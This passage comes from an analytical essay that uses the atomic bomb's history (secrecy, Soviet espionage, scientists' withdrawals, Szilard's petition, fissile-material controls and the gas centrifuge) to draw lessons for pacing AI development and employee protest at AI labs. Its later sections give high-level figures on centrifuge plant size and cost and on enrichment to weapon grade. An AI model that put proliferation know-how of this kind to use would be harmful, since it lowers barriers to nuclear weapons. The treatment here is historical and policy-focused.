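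Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may not have mattered much in the end, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

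Ord credits Szilard as one of the people who changed the course of events, partly for keeping the graphite and plutonium results quiet. But he describes the atomic scientists' schemes as a whole as having some notable successes "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

Ord's evidence on Germany supports Grace's verdict better than it supports his own praise of Szilard. Ord describes a programme that had lost many of its best scientists, used an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945, and had leaders who never made the case for a large expansion. These problems are enough to explain its failure. Grace's word "unrelated" goes slightly too far, because dependence on heavy water was one of the German difficulties and secrecy may have prolonged it. MIRI's summary also describes the campaign as largely ending with the French refusal in 1939, which is hard to reconcile with the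 papers withheld in 1940.

According to the history of classification, secrecy probably delayed the American bomb significantly, because Briggs did not pass on the British report and Breit was secretive about his own part of the research. The same history traces compartmentalisation, the rule that people learn only what their task requires, to civilian science administrators who wanted to convince the armed forces that professors could keep a secret. The army later took over the system and made it stricter. Wellerstein considers these secrecy institutions the most important result of Szilard's campaign, and says their founders expected them to be temporary.

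### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov was well placed to notice missing papers because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"), he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but the Nuclear Museum also dates Flerov's letters to 1942, and few papers would have been missing before Breit's committee began its work in the summer of 1940.

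Stalin's government probably learned little from the gap in the journals. A spy had sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb research in September 1941, and by early 1942 others had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on the problem. A country without spies would have learned much more from the missing names. According to *Reflections*, physicists in Germany and Japan noticed them too.

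A second slip of this kind came from the Smyth Report, the official history of the project that the US government published on 12 August 1945. Groves wanted it because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, and a published account would make clear what they could discuss and what might put them in prison. The first printing included a sentence about a technical problem with reactors, which the censors had meant to leave out and removed from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and realised that the problem must be important.

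The Smyth Report was useful to outsiders even though it was censored. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of Pennsylvania physicists, none of them expert in the subjects involved, who held seminars on the bomb based on the report and the plentiful prewar literature. The report had large gaps, however, and barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium.

### What Soviet spies carried

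The Soviet Union learned far more from spies than from journals. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that his latest batch of stolen documents contained about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages. The most important sources included John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, and two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. The physicists were Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, and Theodore Hall, an American who had gone there as a teenager. Most of the spies acted out of conviction, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money.

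Ord infers that key ideas leaked about two months to two years after each breakthrough. His chronology, with a few well-known dates added, allows a rough check:

| What leaked | Western programmes had it | Moscow had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors can run on natural uranium | July 1939 (theory), December 1942 (working reactor) | March 1943 | 44 months, or 3 |
| Reactors can make material for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
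| British finding that a bomb was feasible | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| The idea of an implosion bomb | 1943 | October 1944 or March 1945 | 1 to 2 years |
| Detailed plans of that bomb | July 1945 (first test) | October 1945 | 3 months |

Ord's range holds for everything from 1941 on. The two ideas from 1939 and 1940 took much longer, probably because the Soviet Union then had a small programme of its own and few people asking the right questions. (The two dates for implosion are both Ord's. His list of leaks has Moscow learning of the technique in March 1945, but elsewhere he says that Hall described the bomb in detail the previous October.)

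Espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The upper figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who reasons mainly that spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943, when the Soviets would otherwise have read about it in August 1945. This assumes that they would not have thought of it themselves. Physicists in America, Germany and Britain had all done so within about a year of one another, which suggests that a more active Soviet programme would have too. Uranium was also scarce, so the Soviets would have spent part of any time saved on research waiting for ore. Two years therefore looks like the top of the range.

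Soviet spying may have been exceptionally successful because the Soviet Union had help that few countries could count on. Communism attracted many educated people in the 1930s, and one contemporary estimated that about 150 students at Cambridge belonged to communist cells. For most of the war, the spies were also helping an ally. Ord partly accepts this argument but still expects spying to work well in future, since the Soviets succeeded against a wartime project with wartime security.

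### Knowing that a bomb was possible

The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work at all. Early estimates of how much uranium it would need differed enormously. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a calculation that an explosion would require tens of tons, and a government that believed him would not have tried to build a bomb. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only pounds.

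Ord compares the decision to fund a bomb project to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only a sufficient bid wins anything. A government that spends too little loses the money and has no weapon. Suppose a government values a bomb at three times the project's cost but gives the project only a one in four chance of working. On average it would get back three-quarters of what it spent, so it stays out. Once somebody else has exploded a bomb, the government can be nearly certain that its own project would work, and the same project is worth nearly three times its cost.

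The American programme began in earnest after British scientists reported that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. Wellerstein says that the official American view by 1941 had been that reactors were probably feasible but bombs would be too difficult. A British emissary persuaded several influential Americans otherwise, above all Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt had produced only a small committee, and Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter.

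Moscow had a summary of the same British research within two months but did much less with it. Flerov told Stalin in April 1942 that the main argument against uranium was that "it would be too good if the problem could be solved". In 1943 the Soviet project still had only about 20 scientists. The stolen documents had been enough to justify a small project, but Stalin expanded it massively only after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. No amount of security could have kept that fact secret once the weapon had been used.

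### From leaks to lead time

Ord argues from the speed of the leaks that AI safety research has to go on alongside the rest of AI development. Another approach is to make systems more powerful first and leave most of the work on control until shortly before they reach general intelligence. Ord objects that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years, so rivals would be just behind and the leader would have almost no time to spare.

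The bomb doesn't support the step from leaked ideas to close rivals. A lead lasts as long as the secret plus the time a rival needs to act on it:

lead = time until the idea leaks + time to build

Moscow had detailed plans three months after the first American test, but it took another 46 months to test a bomb, which was closely modelled on the American one. The American lead was therefore about four years, sixteen times as long as the plans took to leak. Britain is an even clearer case of the delay between having the knowledge and testing a bomb. Its physicists had worked at Los Alamos, but it did not test one until 1952. The hydrogen bomb fits Ord's argument better, since the Soviet Union was only one to three years behind, depending on which of its tests one counts.

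After a leak, a developer keeps more of its lead if rivals still have a lot of work to do. For the first atomic bombs, that work meant building mines, reactors and factories. If AI methods are easier to act on than bomb plans were, Ord's worry applies more to AI than it did to the bomb.

His conclusion is stronger than his argument for it, because whoever is ahead cannot know how long the lead will last. The Americans badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. A lead also does not guarantee that anyone will use the time well. In September 1945 Bush urged President Truman to exchange scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union as a step towards international control, warning that the alternative was a secret arms race. Governments discussed control, then gave up on it as relations with Moscow worsened.

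The Manhattan Project's scientists did one piece of safety research early. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to report it to his superior, but further calculations soon satisfied the group, including Teller, that it could not happen. The first test was still three years away and hardly any of the money had been spent, so stopping would have wasted little if the calculations had shown otherwise. But wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking them, and Ord is not sure that such work deserved complete trust. Even in 1954, American weapon scientists with far more experience tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

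## Whether contributors can stop a technology by withdrawing

A scientist who cannot keep a discovery secret can still refuse to work on its applications. How much this achieves depends on replaceability, or how soon others would do the same work. A team that quits delays the technology by a week if its closest rival is a week behind, and may stop it for good if nobody else is trying.

### A model of independent teams

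Suppose that k teams work on the same technology independently and that each has the same constant chance of finishing, at a rate of λ per year. The rates add up, so the average wait for the first team to finish is

expected time to first arrival = 1 / (kλ)

With λ = 0.2, a single team takes five years on average to succeed. With five teams, the first success takes one year on average, and one team quitting delays it by three months. With two teams, it takes 2.5 years on average, and one team quitting delays it by another 2.5 years.

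When one of five teams quits, the average delay is only three months. That team would have finished first one time in five, and otherwise its departure makes no difference. When it would have finished first, the earliest of the other four teams finishes 1.25 years later on average, so the average delay across all cases is a fifth of that.

One person's withdrawal from a team has a much smaller effect. If a single project has a thousand equally useful scientists and an expected wait of five years (a rate of 0.2 per year), one resignation lengthens the wait by about two days, or less if the project hires a replacement.

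Real teams are unequal, though. If one of five teams has a rate of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, the expected wait is still one year, but losing the strong team lengthens it to five years, while losing a weak one adds only 19 days. Teams also share results, so a team that stops publishing slows the others, although they keep what it has already published. And a constant rate fits searching for an idea better than building a factory, because a mostly built factory is far more likely to be finished this year than one just begun.

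Rivals who are speeding up because they fear one another may slow down when one of them drops out. But they may also take over whatever that rival loses. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that every week an AI company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and the best researchers.

The most important omission for anyone planning a protest is that people can leave together. If five equal teams quit one after another, the first departure adds three months to the expected wait, the second five months, the third ten months and the fourth two and a half years. The fifth departure ends the work. The first team to leave therefore causes the shortest delay, with no guarantee that any other team will follow.

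### Rotblat, the petition and the hydrogen bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was the first to withdraw, and nobody followed him. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, who had joined to stop Hitler from using such a weapon unopposed. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed for most of that year because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided to leave after American intelligence officers reached Strasbourg in late 1944 and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

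Before Rotblat left, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. He told colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

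The Americans tested their first bomb less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his absence delayed them. The project could easily do without one physicist, but security officials had good reason to care more about his explanation for leaving, since it applied to everyone who had joined because of Germany.

Szilard acted with others, but he did not ask anyone to withdraw. On 17 July 1945, the day after the test, he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". Without threatening to stop work, they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

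Gest traced what happened to the petition in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He had signed at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's site in Tennessee, and later found 67 signatures from there in the National Archives. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating the petition. Groves had the papers sent through a chain of officers, so they reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, only on 1 August. An assistant then put them in the secret file. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

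The petition should not be judged only by its failure to prevent the bombing. Szilard later said he had already known that he could not talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, and that he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. In his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and said the project's scientists would have far less excuse for staying silent. But the petition did little even as a public record, because the army kept it secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard that Groves presumably feared readers would conclude that dissension had slowed the work.

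In 1949 the scientists who objected had far better access to the government. Two months after the first Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, and two of them, the physicists Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

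Truman could overrule his advisers because other able physicists wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, among them Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Several opponents of the bomb then worked on it, including Fermi and Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war. Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought his father, a factory designer, was the only person who had left the programme over the hydrogen bomb. So 1949 is good evidence that advice alone could not stop a determined president, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened if Fermi, Bethe and a few dozen others had refused to work.

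### Starting a project and stopping one

The people who sped up the bomb achieved much more. Szilard's approach to Roosevelt in 1939 did little beyond involving the government. In 1941 the British emissary Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, prompted Washington to act. Ord describes how Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered the British report, which Briggs had filed away. Oliphant took the results straight to Lawrence, and the two of them pressed for a full programme. After the war, Szilard joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

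Ord thinks individuals may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more. He admits that his list of influential people favours those who turned out to matter, so it's a poor guide to how much influence someone who tries can expect to have. Historians remember Oliphant's journey, but not those of people who argued for a weapon without success.

Still, starting a project should be easier than stopping one. A supporter needs only one sponsor and can try another if the first refuses, as Oliphant did when Briggs proved useless, while an opponent needs every possible sponsor to refuse. If ten officials could each launch a project, and each had an independent one in ten chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would be about 65 per cent.

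Two cases from the same years complicate this, because in each a few people greatly delayed a nuclear programme by failing to act. Briggs held up the American programme for months by doing nothing with a document. In Germany, physicists showed in April 1942 that their test reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did the same. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, recognised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a massive expansion. He and his colleagues hadn't asked, and the programme stayed small. Ord does not suggest that Briggs or the German physicists meant to prevent a bomb.

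Both cases come from before the government in question had committed itself, when a project may depend on whether one or two people argue for it. By the time Rotblat left, the American factories were running and the army had thousands of other people to finish the job. The timing of a withdrawal seems to matter at least as much as who withdraws. But people have the least evidence about where the work will lead early on, when refusing would achieve the most.

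### The fear of a German bomb

Many scientists who joined the atomic bomb effort early did so because they thought Germany was ahead. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls told the British government that no shelter could protect a population from such a bomb, and that the best defence was the ability to retaliate with one. They therefore wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with it. Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the idea and told nobody. He said it was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had probably had it too. In other words, he thought scientists working for Hitler could pursue the idea without him.

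Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, has argued that these scientists were in a race that did not exist. The German government decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. On his account, the scientists' lobbying and work mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He thinks it unclear whether the United States would have made such an effort in peacetime, when the cost would have been harder to justify. He sees the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the Americans had about forty.

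Ord replies that the fear of Germany was reasonable, given what people knew at the time. The German government had backed nuclear research before the American government did. It also had the industrial capacity; by Ord's account, it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Germany lacked enough exceptional scientists, partly because the Nazis had driven so many out, but nobody abroad could be sure how much that would matter. Ord concedes that the race probably made a German bomb a little more likely, because signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

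Belfield and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to join on the evidence they had, and Ord defends the decision to race but not the decision to continue once the race was over. From late 1944, fear of Germany was no longer a good reason to stay. Those who signed the 1945 petition wrote that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack on the United States, yet they were still employed on the project. According to Rotblat, the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

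Belfield's estimate of a decade is a guess, but a general refusal could plausibly have delayed the bomb by several years. Britain could not have afforded a programme on the American scale during the war, and the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. The Allies could have replaced any one scientist, but replacing them all would have been nearly impossible. To cause such a delay, the scientists would have had to refuse together, and it is hard to blame them for not doing so in 1941, when Hitler controlled most of Europe and the best available evidence suggested that his physicists might be ahead.

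### Protest by AI employees

Employees at AI companies have more often acted in large groups. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

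The staff revolt at OpenAI ended much faster. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and within days more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees had power over OpenAI because it could not have replaced so many people at once, but their threat gave them no power over the technology, since they would have done the same research at Microsoft. They also used the threat against a board that had a formal duty to put the company's mission ahead of its investors.

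Resignations can even add a competitor. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. In the model above, a third team shortens the expected wait from 30 months to 20. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who left that spring, won a specific change at the company. He refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI, although this put most of his family's wealth at risk. When the story came out, OpenAI stopped asking for such promises and released former employees from existing ones.

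The largest joint action across companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported its launch on 28 July, and the number of signers has since risen to 1,171. The signers work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

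ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates what the employees want. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which would make a slowdown possible. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

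The statement's signers, like those of Szilard's petition, ask a government to act and do not threaten to stop work. They are in a better position than his signers were, because they work for competing companies and could slow several of them at once. The statement's effect is hard to tell. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace in September and Altman agreed, but the statement may have expressed what the leaders already thought, since a company's chief scientist was among the signers. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

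Employees who act in small numbers remain easy to remove. In October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes as a "breach of trust". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. They had warned colleagues about possible new designs that would make models more capable but harder to understand, and had urged companies to cooperate more on safety.

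Outsiders cannot tell who is right while OpenAI withholds the details. In their open letter, the three researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI's research leaders have since said they agree that keeping models' reasoning open to inspection requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The company also disclosed a pilot in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems, although METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. It is unclear whether the dispute prompted either step.

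Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, is more hopeful about this kind of pressure. He argues that staff objections work because companies fear losing the people they need, and because many people inside them want to do the right thing. Kokotajlo's case supports him, and the Maven protest partly does. In both, the employees asked for something their own company could grant. A company can drop a contract or a clause without worrying much about what its rivals do next, but it is far more reluctant to give up its place in the race, because its rivals would carry on.

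*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by late November many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some staff wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous, so it's hard to know how widespread these views are, but Amodei confirmed part of the report and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, employees who persuaded a single leading lab to stop for good would delay the frontier by a few months at most.

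The warnings may have more effect through politics than through any one employer. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". In 1945, Groves was able to keep Szilard's petition from the president and the public. Congress can call AI employees to testify in public and make rules for all the American labs at once.

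## Fissile material as a chokepoint, and how the gas centrifuge weakened it

A country that has the knowledge and the scientists to design an atomic bomb still has to make the fissile material for it. Secrecy limited the ideas behind the bomb to a few people for a few years at most, and no scientist who quit noticeably delayed the American programme. Making fissile material was a much bigger obstacle. For about thirty years after the Second World War, only countries with substantial money and industry could do it, and governments based most of their nuclear controls on that fact.

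### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The American bomb cost $1.83 billion by the end of the war, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, according to Ord. About 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, mostly for enriching uranium. Another 20 per cent went to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. The design laboratory at Los Alamos received only 4 per cent, about a twentieth of what the government spent at the two sites that made the fissile material.

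At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were so bad that workers kept leaving, and about 500,000 people worked on it at one time or another. Two-thirds of the labour went into building the plants and the rest into running them. By comparison, between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a breakthrough in theory. Grind is steady progress from large amounts of money or less skilled labour. He warns that judging the work by its budget makes insight look easier than it was. All the scientific work came to only 8 per cent of the cost, but few people could do it, and he doubts that the Americans would have finished the implosion bomb in time without three particular experts.

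Good design ideas were also scarce at first, but once someone had them, others could copy them. Soviet spies could steal the plans of the implosion bomb, but not an industrial site like the uranium enrichment complex at Oak Ridge. Each new country had to do the long work of producing fissile material itself, even if it got all the insight from someone else. Control of the material therefore lasted longer than control of the design.

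Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and the early plants that made it were too big to hide easily. Outsiders cannot withhold material that a country makes at home, so governments tried to withhold the reactors, enrichment plants and parts needed to make it. This could work only as long as few countries could build these things themselves.

American spending also overstates what a bomb had to cost, because the United States was in a hurry and funded every promising method at once. Its uranium process cost about three times as much as its plutonium process and produced fewer bombs. The plutonium bomb required less laborious production but more insight to design, so once the design had leaked, plutonium was the cheaper route to a bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain and France all started with plutonium.

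### The plan to own the plants

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the earliest serious plan for controlling fissile material, and the most radical. That January, the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, had set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its proposal, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The report proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could make fissile material. National governments would keep only activities too harmless to lead to a bomb.

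Because enrichment is dual-use, an inspector who visits a nationally owned plant has to guess what its owner intends. The plan was meant to solve this problem by barring countries from owning such plants. An inspector who found one would then have found a violation, whatever the owner said it was for. According to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and it depended on the Soviet Union taking part.

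Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added swift penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He introduced the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls.

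The order of steps mattered to both governments because neither trusted the other enough to go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. In return, Moscow would have got what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a blog post, calls a "pinky promise" that Washington would disarm later. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in the world before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

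Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. If that's right, it is unfair to blame Baruch's penalties, since Moscow would probably have rejected a gentler draft too.

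The US offer of 1946 is little evidence of whether international ownership would have worked, because nobody tried it. The United States could make the offer only while it had a monopoly to give up. Talks continued until the Soviet test of August 1949, and the UN commission that hosted them closed in 1952.

### A treaty, inspectors and a suppliers' club

The IAEA, founded in 1957, got a much weaker role than the authority proposed in 1946. It checks what owners do with their plants but does not own the plants itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made these checks an obligation for most of the world. The treaty let only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. The others promised not to have them and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would eventually disarm. By 2014,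 according to the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and newly independent South Sudan were outside the treaty.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main countries that exported nuclear equipment then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will sell only under certain conditions. The group was an attempt to control a chokepoint jointly, and it depends on every important supplier being a member.

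IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. A plant's operator declares how much nuclear material it has, receives and sends out, and the inspectors measure samples, check seals and review camera footage to see whether the declaration is true. They then work out how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be zero, but it never is, because no measurement is exact. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the agency's thresholds for directly usable material are technically indefensible. If somebody could make a bomb from less, inspectors would need to detect even smaller losses.

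Even perfect accounts would not stop a government from breaking its promise. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that safeguards are meant to detect proliferation, not prevent it. Inspectors are supposed to notice a violation early enough for other governments to step in, and fear of detection is supposed to deter violations. Safeguards can therefore fail because inspectors never find the plant, or because its owner can make the material faster than other governments can react.

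For the first few decades, governments worried mainly about plutonium. A chapter by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) describes their response. They replaced research reactors that made weapons-grade plutonium with models that made very little. They promoted a type of power reactor that operators refuel only every year or two, so that anyone who took fuel out early to get plutonium better suited to weapons would attract attention. In the 1970s the United States gave up extracting plutonium from used fuel at home, partly to persuade other countries that they didn't need to do it either.

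Governments promoted reactors that made plutonium harder to get, but these reactors run on enriched uranium, which gave other countries a respectable reason to enrich it themselves. In the 1950s and 1960s only the major weapon states could supply enriched uranium. This gave Washington and Moscow some influence over their customers, until the customers began to dislike it. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared a shortage. Japan, Australia, Italy, Sweden and several other countries already had centrifuge programmes with the stated aim of supplying themselves, and the pause in orders made their case look stronger.

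### What the centrifuge changed

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many together. Scientists suggested the method in 1919, but the wartime bomb programmes could not get the machines to run reliably. After the war, a Soviet team that included a captured Austrian, Gernot Zippe, made it work. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and American intelligence agents eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

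Ord estimates that the centrifuge was about 50 times as efficient as earlier methods, although the improvements that made it practical were fairly minor and relied on existing techniques. He thinks the wartime teams failed mainly because they settled on a basic design too early. In his terms, a modest amount of insight had removed most of the grind. That made control harder, because the grind was the part that spies could not pass on.

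In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant would need little power and give few outward signs of its existence. The commission's staff recommended secrecy and safeguards. Its experts thought a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would still need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, according to papers in the National Security Archive.

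By 2014, enriching uranium for a bomb took far less labor, space and electricity than it had during the war. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, perhaps for as little as $20 million.

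The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge took about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget, or nearly $8 billion in 2016 prices, roughly 400 times the $20 million cost of a small centrifuge plant. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the centrifuge's cost advantage, because the Oak Ridge plant could supply far more than one bomb a year. But a country that wants only a few bombs doesn't need the larger output, and almost any government can afford $20 million.

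Centrifuges also make it much easier to turn a civilian programme into a military one. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms in total for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent has 25, and uranium enriched to 90 per cent has just over one. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade therefore removes about 115 of the 139 unwanted atoms. This is only a rough guide to the effort involved, but it shows why a country with a large stock of reactor fuel is already most of the way to weapon-grade uranium.

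With older enrichment methods, switching a plant from reactor fuel to highly enriched uranium was slow. Wood and colleagues say that a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel can make the switch within days. A plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year. Even if inspectors saw the switch and reported it at once, other governments would have very little time to agree on a response.

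Hidden plants are an even harder problem. A centrifuge plant uses little electricity, leaks almost nothing, and can look like an ordinary industrial building from outside. Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to detect one remotely unless someone already knows where to look. Inspectors may therefore account for all the material at declared plants and still miss a hidden one.

Forbidding national enrichment is difficult because peaceful programmes have a use for it. Buying enriched uranium abroad is usually cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a country paid three times the market price to enrich its own, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. Many governments would accept that extra cost to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Many also resent being asked to give up another right when none of the original nuclear powers has disarmed.

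### Kemp's study of twenty countries

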